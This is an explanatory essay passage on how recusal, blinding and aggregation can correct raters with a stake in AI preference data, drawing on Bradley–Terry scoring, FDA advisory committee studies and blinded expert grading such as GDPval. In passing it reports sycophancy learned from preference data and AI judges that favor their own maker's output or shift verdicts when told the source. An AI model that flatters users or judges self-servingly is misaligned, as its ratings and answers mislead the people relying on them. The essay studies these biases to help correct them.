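# Recusal, blinding and bias modeling as remedies for raters with a stake in what they judge

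## What it means for a rater to have a stake, and where each remedy acts

Much of the data that developers use to train and compare language models comes from people who rate the outputs of AI systems. A rater typically reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some are interested raters, meaning that the verdict affects their finances, their reputation or the success of a cause they support. There are three kinds of remedy. Recusal keeps raters away from the items in which they have a stake. Blinding hides which company, model or person produced an output. Aggregation combines many ratings into one score, and a well-chosen rule for doing so can let opposed interests cancel out, or can estimate a rater's bias and subtract it. Drug regulators, sports federations and public fact-checking projects have used such remedies for longer than AI developers have.

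### From a comparison to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model on people's preferences, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the preferred one. The form may allow finer grades. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties, though developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary choice before training. They then fit a reward model to the choices. This second model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how well people would like the response. Further training pushes the language model toward responses with high numbers.

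The step from choices to numbers rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged.

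The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to reduce a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, over all the comparisons. If the annotator's chosen response already scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and the adjustment is larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the output is a proxy, not an absolute measurement.

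A leaderboard uses the same formula, but with one score per model instead of one per response. The best-known example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a public website where visitors give a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes are used to calculate a Bradley–Terry rating for each model. The company has also published the code, and LMArena's *Arena Rank* describes an extension, used for the site's style-controlled rankings, that accounts for contextual features. LMArena claims that the votes have changed how developers train models and which models they release. The company has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is even partly true, quite a few people have reason to care which models win the votes.

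The formula has a term for each item but none for the rater. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that RLHF methods of this kind assume a single reward function for everyone, although annotators' preferences may vary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes further, arguing that the fitted score summarizes a way of aggregating comparisons, which depends on whom the developer sampled and how the votes were counted, rather than any neutral "human preference". So if a third of the annotators own shares in one company, some of the resulting bias can end up in the reward model, which has no term to identify it.

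### Why judges should have nothing to gain

The idea that good judgment requires some distance from one's own interests is old. Hume conjectured in the eighteenth century that people who make moral judgments step back in imagination from their particular interests, and that this explains why they agree as much as they do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* recounts. John Rawls turned the idea into a list of explicit conditions in his 1951 *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He wanted a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests, and he proposed collecting the considered judgments of competent judges and then looking for principles that would reproduce them, case by case. The method depends on the quality of the judgments that go into it, roughly as a reward model does.

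Rawls asks four things of a competent judge: normal intelligence, knowledge of the world and of the facts of the case, reasonableness, and a sympathetic grasp of the interests in conflict. He does not list freedom from any stake, and he does not expect a judge to be without leanings. On his account, a reasonable person knows or tries to know his own predilections and makes a conscientious effort to allow for them.

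Rawls bars personal gain one step later, when he says which of a competent judge's judgments should count. The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the decision (nobody will punish him for deciding one way) and, so far as possible, must not "stand to gain in any immediate and personal way", because fear and partiality are known obstacles to finding out what is just. Disinterest is thus a condition on each judgment rather than part of the judge's general competence, so the same judge can be fit for one case and unfit for the next. Recusal item by item follows the same logic. The wording seems to allow a judge whose profession or party benefits, as long as he doesn't benefit directly himself.

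Rawls relies on aggregation too. He writes that individual predilections will tend to cancel out once the principles cover the judgments of many people on a wide variety of cases. That is plausible when people's leanings differ, but a leaning that all the judges share would not cancel out. Rawls also requires a considered judgment to be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. This doesn't guard against a shared leaning, which would produce the same agreement. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, makes a related objection that if near-unanimity is part of the definition of a considered judgment, the procedure may justify little beyond what people widely accept anyway.

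Rawls allowed that when a principle that has otherwise proved itself conflicts with some group of judgments, competent people may on reflection drop the judgments, and may then find that a narrow bias had caused them. But the principle was accepted because it fit other judgments from the same kind of judge, so a bias that runs through all the judgments could survive this test too. His later work moved from competent judges to the original position, a thought experiment that uses blinding, since people choose principles without knowing what place in society they will occupy.

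### Four kinds of interest

Betting on AI models gives the clearest example of a source interest, a stake in who or what produced the output. In 2025 an online market took bets on which company would have the top model on 31 August, and the Chatbot Arena score settled them. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31*, a listing of that market, shows $2 million in volume and 3,554 traders. Each trader could also have voted on the leaderboard. They had an incentive to move the result, but the listing offers no evidence that any of them voted to do so. That incentive was growing. AI trading volume on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on real-world events, reached ten times its January level that year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

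A content interest is a stake in what the output says. For example, a party activist comparing two summaries of a tax bill might not care which company's model wrote each one, but she has a stake if one summary helps her side. Hiding the model names does not remove that stake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the standard way of learning from pooled comparisons can create incentives to report strategically when groups differ in what they want. An activist who expects the other side to outvote her has a reason to misreport her view.

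Some interests extend to the whole pool of raters. Lambert relays a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. The concern is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth. Someone who states an opinion in a prompt has a small stake in hearing that it is sound. All voters on Arena judge answers to their own prompts, so they have this stake whenever their prompt states an opinion. An interest like this adds to shared bias, the part of the raters' bias that they all have in common.

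Finally, an interest can belong to whoever hires the raters. Lambert explains that the company buying the data and the vendor supplying it agree on long instructions, with corner cases and priorities, before annotators begin. Suppose the buyer earns more when users come back often, and its instructions therefore place warmth above accuracy. Annotators with no stake of their own would apply that priority in every comparison. This interest is structural, meaning that it comes from how the rating is organized, commissioned and paid for, and remains when the raters change.

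These kinds can overlap because "source" and "content" describe what an interest attaches to, while "shared" and "structural" describe who holds it. For example, doctors on a panel that compares a machine's advice with advice from other doctors may well all share a source interest.

### Interest, error and taste

Rawls defines an interest as any need, want or liking for some good. That is too broad for the study of raters, since it would count anyone who likes short answers as an interested party. Here, a rater has a stake if they gain or lose by how the item is rated. A rough test is to imagine the stake gone and ask whether the rating would change. A trader who has sold his position, for example, no longer has a reason to favor one company's model. Liking bullet points is not a stake in this sense, because the rater would still like them with nothing to gain or lose. Neither is accepting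 a wrong date, which is a mistake the rater will probably correct after looking it up.

Error and taste cause many of the problems in preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false, which is an error. Lambert lists a preference for long answers and certain formatting habits among the known biases of such data, and these seem more like tastes. Sycophancy is harder to classify because liking an answer that agrees with the opinion in the prompt is a taste when that opinion is a stranger's, but becomes more like an interest when it is the rater's own.

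Ordinary quality checks on annotators look for something else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, sort annotation responses into four types:

- non-attitudes, where the person has no opinion and answers anyway;
- constructed preferences, which the person assembles on the spot and which shift with the wording;
- measurement artifacts, which come from a faulty task or from different readings of a word such as "helpful";
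- genuine preferences.

The paper's main diagnostic is whether ratings are consistent across closely similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs of such prompts, about 20% of the pairs examined. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, scores differed by that much in all 14 pairs, and 91% of the annotators had at least one such difference.

An interested rater would pass most of these checks. The trader favors the same company today and next week, however the question is worded, so he looks like someone with a genuine preference, whose answers Ghafouri and colleagues would keep as training signal. Filtering for consistency could raise the share of interested raters in the pool, because it removes disinterested people who are unsure. One of their tests for a genuine preference, whether it predicts what the person actually chooses, might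 catch him, but to apply it the developer would have to know which model he uses at home.

### The rating equation

A simple equation keeps these pieces apart:

rating = quality + (rater's bias × whether the item touches the interest) + noise

The score that rater $i$ gives item $j$ is $y_{ij} = q_j + b_i t_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$. The term $q_j$ is the item's quality, and $b_i$ is the number of points the rater adds (or subtracts, if negative) when an item touches the interest. The variable $t_j$ is 1 if the item touches the interest and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise from passing errors and moods. The equation is a simplification because real interests come in degrees and raters with different tastes may not agree that an item has one true quality.

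It carries over to pairwise choices. Put the biased ratings into the Bradley–Terry formula and the chance that rater $i$ prefers A to B becomes

$$\sigma\big(q_A - q_B + b_i(t_A - t_B)\big).$$

If both answers touch the interest, or neither does, the bias drops out. Interested raters do their damage on mixed pairs.

Recusal removes raters with a large $b_i$ from the items where $t_j$ is 1. Blinding limits what raters can see, which for a source interest effectively sets $t_j$ to 0 for every item. Aggregation keeps the same raters and items but changes how the ratings are combined.

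Suppose answer A has quality 6.0 and bears on the raters' interest, while answer B has quality 6.5 and does not. Five raters have biases of +2, +2, 0, 0 and −1, and there is no noise. They rate A 8, 8, 6, 6 and 5, and they all rate B 6.5. A averages 6.6 and wins, although B is the better answer. The table shows A's score under each remedy, first with these biases and then with every rater's bias raised by one point. B stays at 6.5 throughout.

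| How the score is formed | A's score, original biases | A's score, every bias raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 6.60 | 7.60 |
| Mean after recusal of the two most biased raters | 5.67 | 6.67 |
| Median of all five | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Mean, with the source hidden (source interest only) | 6.00 | 6.00 |

With the original biases, recusal and the median both put B back on top. Recusal requires somebody to know who the two raters are. It also overcorrects, because the rater with the opposite bias stays on the panel and pulls A below its true quality. If B's quality had been 5.8, recusal would have made the wrong answer win. The median can be used without knowing anyone's stake, but it works only as long as the raters who lean one way are a minority. By contrast, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest rating still leaves A at 6.67, because it removes only one of the two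 8s.

Pairwise votes behave similarly. If each rater votes for the answer they rate higher, B wins by three votes to two, since a majority vote works like a median. If the votes are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one rating point equal to one unit of score, A wins about 51% of comparisons, compared with 38% when the raters are unbiased.

If every rater has one extra point of bias, both repairs fail. The median now gives A 7.0, recusal of the same two raters leaves it at 6.67, and the simple vote goes to A by four to one. Only blinding still works, and only if the interest lies in the source and the raters cannot guess it. If the interest lies in the content, the last row of the table does not apply, because hiding the author does not hide the content. The extra point cannot be detected from the scores, because the same five raters without it would also have given 9, 9, 7,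 7 and 6 to an answer of quality 7.0.

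## Recusal: conflicted voters on US drug advisory committees

Measuring the effect of recusal requires knowing each rater's stake and vote, then working out what the result would have been without the votes of raters who had a stake. The best measurements come from the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs, vaccines and medical devices. Members declare their financial ties before each meeting, and the transcripts record how they voted, so researchers can match the two. Unlike a pool of annotators, a committee has about a dozen members, who argue with each other before voting and judge one product at a time. But the basic task is similar, since people with relevant knowledge judge something a company has made.

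### How the agency screens its advisers

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the current procedure. Before a meeting, members fill in a confidential form about investments, grants, contracts and other links to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, they can recuse the member, with or without finding a replacement. They can also grant a waiver if they judge that the interest is too small to matter or that the committee's need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. The agency has to publish its waivers. A separate procedure covers "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with someone who has money at stake. The agency can authorize a member with such an issue to attend, and it doesn't publish the authorization.

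GAO reviewed 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting. Its review of those members led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorizations, so roughly 3% of invitations ended in recusal.

The agency used to let far more people with ties take part. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the agendas and transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter disclosed a conflict. Committee members and voting consultants, who are experts the agency adds for a particular meeting, had a conflict in 28% of their appearances, or more than 800 times. The agency recused committee members 22 times, about 1% of their appearances. It automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15%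 of their net worth, invested in an affected company, and had wide discretion below those limits. The newer counts of 15 recusals and eight permissions reflect a very different practice, though the two sets aren't strictly comparable, partly because some of the earlier disclosures concerned interests too small to need a waiver.

### Counting again without the conflicted

Lurie and colleagues could analyze 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a specific product. They recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. When any conflict was enough for exclusion, the margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favorable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. No majority changed sides.

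The shift in margins is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because removing voters usually shrinks the margin when most votes are favorable. Suppose a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and four of the voters have ties. Without them the vote is 8–0, so the margin falls by four even though everyone agreed. The margin also shrinks after a 9–3 vote if the voters removed are split in the same proportion as those who stay.

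In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) extended the data to 172 product meetings through March 2008 and added vaccines and devices. Excluding voters with ties to the sponsor, the company whose product is under review, made the margin less favorable at 49 meetings and more favorable at 19, but once they left out unanimous votes, the count was 19 against 18. For ties to a competitor, some imbalance remained, with 35 meetings against 19.

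They also found that recusal would have changed 7 of the 139 results. Four decisions would have become ties, and two ties would have become decisions. Only one vote would have gone from yes to no, a 9–6 vote in May 2007 in favor of giving the flu vaccine FluMist to young children.

In the best-known case, however, excluding conflicted voters would have changed the outcome. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. As Lurie and colleagues recount, people who had taken consulting fees from one or more of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% among voters without conflicts. Without those conflicted votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This meeting is not in their data because it took place after their study period and the agency did not classify it as a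 product meeting.

People remember this one meeting because the ties made a difference, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens. It does show that recusal can change the advice when the vote is close and the conflicted voters lean heavily one way. The gap of 37 percentage points doesn't prove that the fees changed anyone's mind, because a company has good reason to hire doctors who already think well of its drug. If that explains the gap, recusal removes honest opinions along with any bought ones, and the committee ends up more skeptical than the profession its members come from.

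### The odd result on competitors

Comparing individual voters avoids the problem with margins. Lurie and colleagues compared conflicted and unconflicted voters within each meeting and then pooled the comparisons, so a drug that everyone liked wouldn't distort the result. A relative risk of 1.20 means that a voter with a tie was 20% more likely to vote for the product than a colleague without one, and 1 means no difference. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

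| Voter's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Both teams also ran a simulation in which each conflicted member voted yes with the same probability as the unconflicted members at that meeting. In the earlier data, the expected number of favorable votes from members with competitor ties was about 29.5 (95% interval 23.5–34.5), and the actual number was 36. In the larger sample, the expected number was 82.5 (72.1–92.9) and the actual number was 95.

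Advisers with financial ties to a rival company tended to vote for the new product, even though they would seem to gain if it failed. The FDA concluded that advisers tend to vote against their financial interests, and it took this as evidence that money does not bias the votes. Ackerley and colleagues followed that interpretation. Lurie and colleagues offered other explanations. They had only 11 usable meetings with sponsor ties, too few to detect much. The agency may also have screened sponsor ties more strictly than competitor ties, or a tie to any drug company might indicate a friendly attitude toward the industry.

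Both teams had a stake in the findings. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and a consultancy under contract to the FDA did the 2009 study. But Public Citizen shared its data, and the two sets of numbers mostly match, so the dispute is about how to interpret them.

The friendly-attitude explanation seems at least as plausible as the agency's. In the rating equation, the bias would then apply to new drugs in general rather than to one company's drugs, and financial ties would be a rough marker of it. Recusing people with ties would incidentally remove some of this bias but leave unpaid enthusiasts on the committee. Votes for a rival's product may also be a poor measure of voting against one's interest, because a company with a similar drug in development might benefit from a lenient precedent. None of these studies tested that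 possibility.

Some voters have ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Ackerley and colleagues counted such people in both groups. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, separated them, using a much larger dataset of 1,379 members and 15,739 votes on individual questions between 1997 and 2011. Members with interests only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting its way, compared with members who had no ties. If the members with no ties split evenly, that would mean about 60% in favor. For members with ties to both sides, the odds ratio was 1.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The largest effect was among people who served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone. Their odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean about 83% in favor under the same assumption.

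Mixed ties may look less harmful because opposed interests partly cancel inside one person, or because an expert who works for several companies depends less on any one of them. However, 1.16 is not far from 1.49, and a result that could be due to chance doesn't rule out a smaller bias, so the result doesn't show that mixed ties are harmless. The finding on advisory boards is more useful in practice because it identifies a kind of tie that a form can cover. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that not all ties are alike, and that simply counting them would lose some of the good along with the bad.

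### The people whom the vote studies miss

All of these results concern advisers whom the FDA allowed to vote. Lurie (2024), who worked at the agency after writing the 2006 paper, makes this point in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*. He told the FDA that in his experience it recuses more members for conflicts than it grants waivers to, and that the recused members probably had the more severe conflicts. He argued against judging the system by the members with waivers, since that leaves out the conflicted members it excluded.

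This makes the weak association between ties and votes hard to interpret. Money may have little influence on such experts, or the screening may have removed the people it influenced most. No one recorded how the recused members would have voted, and the transcripts from 2001 to 2004 leave out the reason for 18 of the 22 recusals.

The agency does not screen members of the public who speak at the meetings in the same way as committee members, so they offer a rough comparison. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect their votes. They found consistent evidence that public speakers with financial conflicts were more likely to support the product, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. This isn't a clean test of screening, because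 speakers choose to come and sponsors help some of them attend. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor flew a speaker to the meeting. A company that lets anyone volunteer to rate its models would face much the same self-selection problem.

The FDA discloses the financial conflicts it waives but not ties that raise appearance issues. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes direct financial conflicts, which fall under section 208 of the federal criminal code, from appearance issues, which fall under section 502 of the ethics regulations. Lurie, a coauthor, says the study covered meetings from 2008 to 2014 and found no association between appearance issues and votes. He calls this reassuring but concedes that the study was not highly powered. He also wants the agency to publish these ties.

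Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the members who are supposed to speak for patients and the public at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. At nearly 11%, the group took money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting.

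The representatives may have told the agency about these ties in private. But the form makes such ties easy to forget, because appearance issues come under the heading "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and does not explicitly mention organizations. Kanter and Mankowitz did not study how the representatives voted, so the effect of the ties is unknown. An unpaid board member of a patients' charity might gain nothing personally from an approval, and so meet Rawls's condition about personal gain, but still care a great deal about whether the charity keeps its largest donor.

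A company can also influence a committee through the briefing documents its members rely on. Lurie objects that the FDA sometimes prepares these documents jointly with the company. Congressional investigators found that the FDA had worked closely with Biogen for months before the committee meeting on the company's drug aducanumab, and had given Biogen a draft of the agency's own review. Recusing every member with Biogen shares would not have changed the documents the remaining members read.

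### What recusal costs

The most obvious drawback of recusal is the loss of expertise. Lurie and colleagues mention a 2005 meeting about how the diabetes drug muraglitazar affects the heart. The committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest, and partly for that reason no cardiologist took part. The recusal may have been correct under the rules, but it removed the person best able to judge the main question.

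Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, turn this into a general objection. In an earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, they report little significant evidence that members vote in their financial interests, and stronger evidence that a member's level of expertise or links with advocacy groups affected the vote, in either direction. They also found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and, unexpectedly, votes for approval became more common.

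If financial ties were the main source of favorable votes, excluding people with ties should have made those votes less common. The result suggests that the choice of replacements can affect votes more than removing the bias does. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the drugs that committees review also change over time. The finding on advocacy groups suggests another problem with recusal, which is that a content interest may influence votes more than money does, while disclosure forms mostly cover money.

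Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* adds that, in Cooper and Golec's data, recommendations from committees with conflicted members agreed more often with the FDA's final decision and with the stock market's predictions. This agreement is weak evidence of quality, because the committee's advice can influence the FDA's decision, and investors try to predict whether a drug will be approved, not whether it should be. A better test would use something like the drug's later safety record.

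The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that trade-offs of this kind are normal. He thinks the maxim that no one should be judge in his own case is a half-truth, because impartiality competes with other things a good institution needs, including expertise, low cost, independence from other bodies, and officials' willingness to act. People with a stake in a decision often have the most reason to learn about it. Selecting decision-makers for ignorance of the matter, as US courts do with jurors, gains impartiality but loses information. Institutional designers should therefore look for the best level of precaution against self-dealing, which will usually be below the maximum.

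One of Vermeule's examples is local tennis tournaments, where the early rounds have no referee and each player calls the balls on their own side of the net. Referees would cost too much, and the arrangement more or less works because each player can retaliate against bad calls. But Vermeule notes that it is fragile and that self-serving calls increase as the match nears its end. Letting biases offset each other is a cheap substitute for neutral judges when the stakes are low, but it works less well when a single call decides the match.

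He does not say how much impartiality to give up, and someone who wants to keep a conflicted expert can always cite the need for expertise. The committee data weaken that justification somewhat. From 2001 to 2004, 7 of 16 committees had conflict rates of 20% or less, and the rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive drugs committee to 51% on the anesthetics committee. Lurie and colleagues take this as a sign that the agency could assemble largely conflict-free committees if it tried hard enough, though that may be easier in some specialties than in others.

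### When everyone has a stake

Recusal requires a replacement, and sometimes a court has none. For example, when federal judges sue over cuts to judicial salaries, the ruling would affect every federal judge. In such cases, an appeals court wrote, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity* that judges may hear a case if virtually every available judge has the same disqualifying interest and the case could not otherwise go ahead.

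Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary. If no impartial court exists, the judges could decline the case and leave the matter to politics, and they often decline cases on other grounds. The best defense he finds is that pay disputes help protect judges from political retaliation, which benefits the public as well as the judges. On this view, the case goes ahead because a biased ruling is better than none, and the rule does not make the judges less biased.

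The same applies when raters share a bias. If every doctor on a panel would rather not see a machine outperform doctors, recusing them leaves people who can't judge the medicine, while keeping them gives a usable but biased verdict. An AI developer has more options than a court, because it can drop an item from the training data or replace the vote with an outside fact, such as a verified diagnosis. It can also use raters with a different stake, although its own employees would hardly be neutral on whether its model beats a doctor.

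### What recusal of annotators would need

Annotators first need to declare their stakes, and the FDA's experience suggests asking them specific questions. A form could ask whether they work for or own shares in an AI company, have bet on a model's ranking, or hold a role in a campaign or professional body. It should ask separately about exclusive ties, given Pham-Kanter's results, and about unpaid roles, given the gap that Kanter and Mankowitz found.

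Dishonest disclosure would be a bigger problem among annotators than on drug committees. Ackerley and colleagues point out that FDA advisers face criminal penalties if they fail to report a relevant interest. The agency could also check their disclosure forms against Open Payments, a public database of industry payments, although Lurie wonders whether it does so routinely. An annotator paid by the task may lose work by declaring a stake, so a developer that wants truthful answers would have to offer other tasks at the same pay.

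The second requirement is assignment by topic. The agency decides recusals meeting by meeting, and a developer could decide them item by item. The same principle keeps a reviewer from judging his own entry and a gymnastics judge from scoring a compatriot. An annotator with shares in one AI company can still compare two poems by another company's model. Assignment is easy to automate for a source interest, because the developer knows which model wrote each item. For a content interest, someone has to label the items first, and a label such as "politics" may miss a question about school lunches that an activist feels strongly about.

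Recusing a shareholder only from pairs in which exactly one answer comes from the company is probably enough when the developer is collecting training data, since interested raters distort only those pairs. It isn't enough on a leaderboard, where someone who has bet on company A also gains when A's closest rival loses to a weak model. This interest is like a committee member's tie to a competitor, and the committee studies give reason not to assume which way it will push the votes.

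Finally, the developer needs a reserve of annotators without the stake. Suppose 28% of a pool has a conflict on some topic, the rate in the 2001–2004 committee data, and each item needs five ratings. If conflicts are independent, a random group of five will have none only 19% of the time. The developer would need to draw about seven people on average to find five who can serve, or about ten at a conflict rate of 51%. This is easy for everyday questions. For questions about heart drugs or tax law, the reserve might be very small, and the developer would face the muraglitazar problem again.

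The reserve raters also have to resemble the people they replace in everything except having a stake. A developer that recuses a company's shareholders but keeps employees of that company's competitors would overcorrect, as in the earlier example with five raters.

A developer could run an experiment that the FDA cannot easily run. It could let the recused annotators rate the items anyway, without telling them which ratings count, and keep those ratings out of the training data. Comparing those ratings with the reserve annotators' ratings of the same items would show how much the two groups differ and in which direction. If they hardly differed, the developer could stop recusing people for that kind of stake and keep their expertise.

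## Blinding: experts who judge AI work against that of their own profession

An accountant who compares a spreadsheet from an AI system with one from another accountant has a source interest, because a judgment in the AI's favor may lower the value of her own work. Every accountant has some version of this interest, so recusal would leave nobody qualified to judge. The courts' rule of necessity deals with the same situation. Blinding lets the experts stay, but it works only if they can't guess who did the work.

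### How much a label changes the verdict

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that gives a rough idea of how much bias blinding can remove. It used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial episode on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. The researchers showed pairs of passages to 556 people, who picked the one that better matched a given style. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

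| What the judges saw | People who chose the AI text | AI models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The authors report an effect on people of 13.7 percentage points, the difference between swapped and correct labels. This compares two opposite beliefs about who wrote the text. The difference between correct labels and none, 7.5 points, is more relevant to deciding whether to blind a comparison. Here it was enough to turn a modest lead for the AI text into roughly a tie. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a label changes the score difference by about 0.3 in either direction.

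These readers had nothing obvious to gain, so the experiment measures prejudice more than self-interest. Professionals whose income is at risk might react more strongly. But the human label named Queneau, so some of the effect may come from the prestige of a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found a similar effect, but only AI models took part in that version.

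The AI models' swing was 34.3 points, two and a half times as large. Language models have no wages to protect, so even a judge without a stake may be biased by knowing the source.

### Unlabeled work in GDPval

In September 2025 OpenAI released *GDPval*, a test of AI models on work that professionals do at a computer (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks and based them on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

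For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation saw the request, ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables, and explained their choices in writing. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, so this was much more careful work than a typical annotation. Each of seven models tried every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professional.

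The experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value $H$, which was 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

so opposite verdicts count as 0 and a tie against a win counts as 0.5. Two people tossing coins would score 50%. The comparison with coins is a little generous to the experts, though, because agreement also rises when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the paper's cost analysis, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who picked its work at random at that rate, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time.

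High agreement is also no evidence of disinterest, since experts who always voted for their own profession would agree 100% of the time.

### How the source leaks

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but acknowledge that experts may still have recognized the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The researchers did not edit style or content because they wanted to judge what the models had produced. They don't estimate how many experts recognized a model.

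Even under blinding, an expert worried about her profession can favor human work if she can tell it from AI work. That is probably easier than recognizing a particular company's model, which an expert with shares in that company would have to do to favor it.

Some of the clues that identify a file as AI work also affect its quality. Before OpenAI improved its instructions to GPT-5, more than half of the PDFs the model made contained black squares. An expert who had graded a few such files could have learned to recognize the model's work, but a client would rightly object to the squares too. The experts considered structure, format and appearance alongside correctness. Claude did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so converting everything to plain text would have removed much of Claude's advantage. A milder edit could delete a model's references to itself and replace em dashes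 without affecting anything a client would pay for.

Several 2026 projects reuse the GDPval tasks, but none of those described here improves the blinding of human experts. They either replace the experts or drop the comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) comes closest to better blinding. Its software extracts cleaned-up content and page images from each deliverable, and an AI judge compares the two deliverables without being told which is which. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

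*RRSI* (2026) uses three AI judges from different makers, shows each pair in both orders and takes the majority verdict. Using different makers matters because an AI judge may prefer its own maker's output. OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed less well with human experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. The other two judges can outvote one that favors its own maker, but a majority vote can't correct a preference for machine-written prose if all three judges have it.

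*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports how many items on the official grading checklist a model satisfies, instead of how often it beats a person. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), the APEX benchmark also uses checklists, written by experts, to grade 400 cases from banking, consulting, law and primary care. A checklist leaves graders less room to favor their own side, because an item such as whether a total is correct has a definite answer. But the choice of items can still favor one kind of work, so the checklist writer's interests matter more.

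### Rewriting everything in one style

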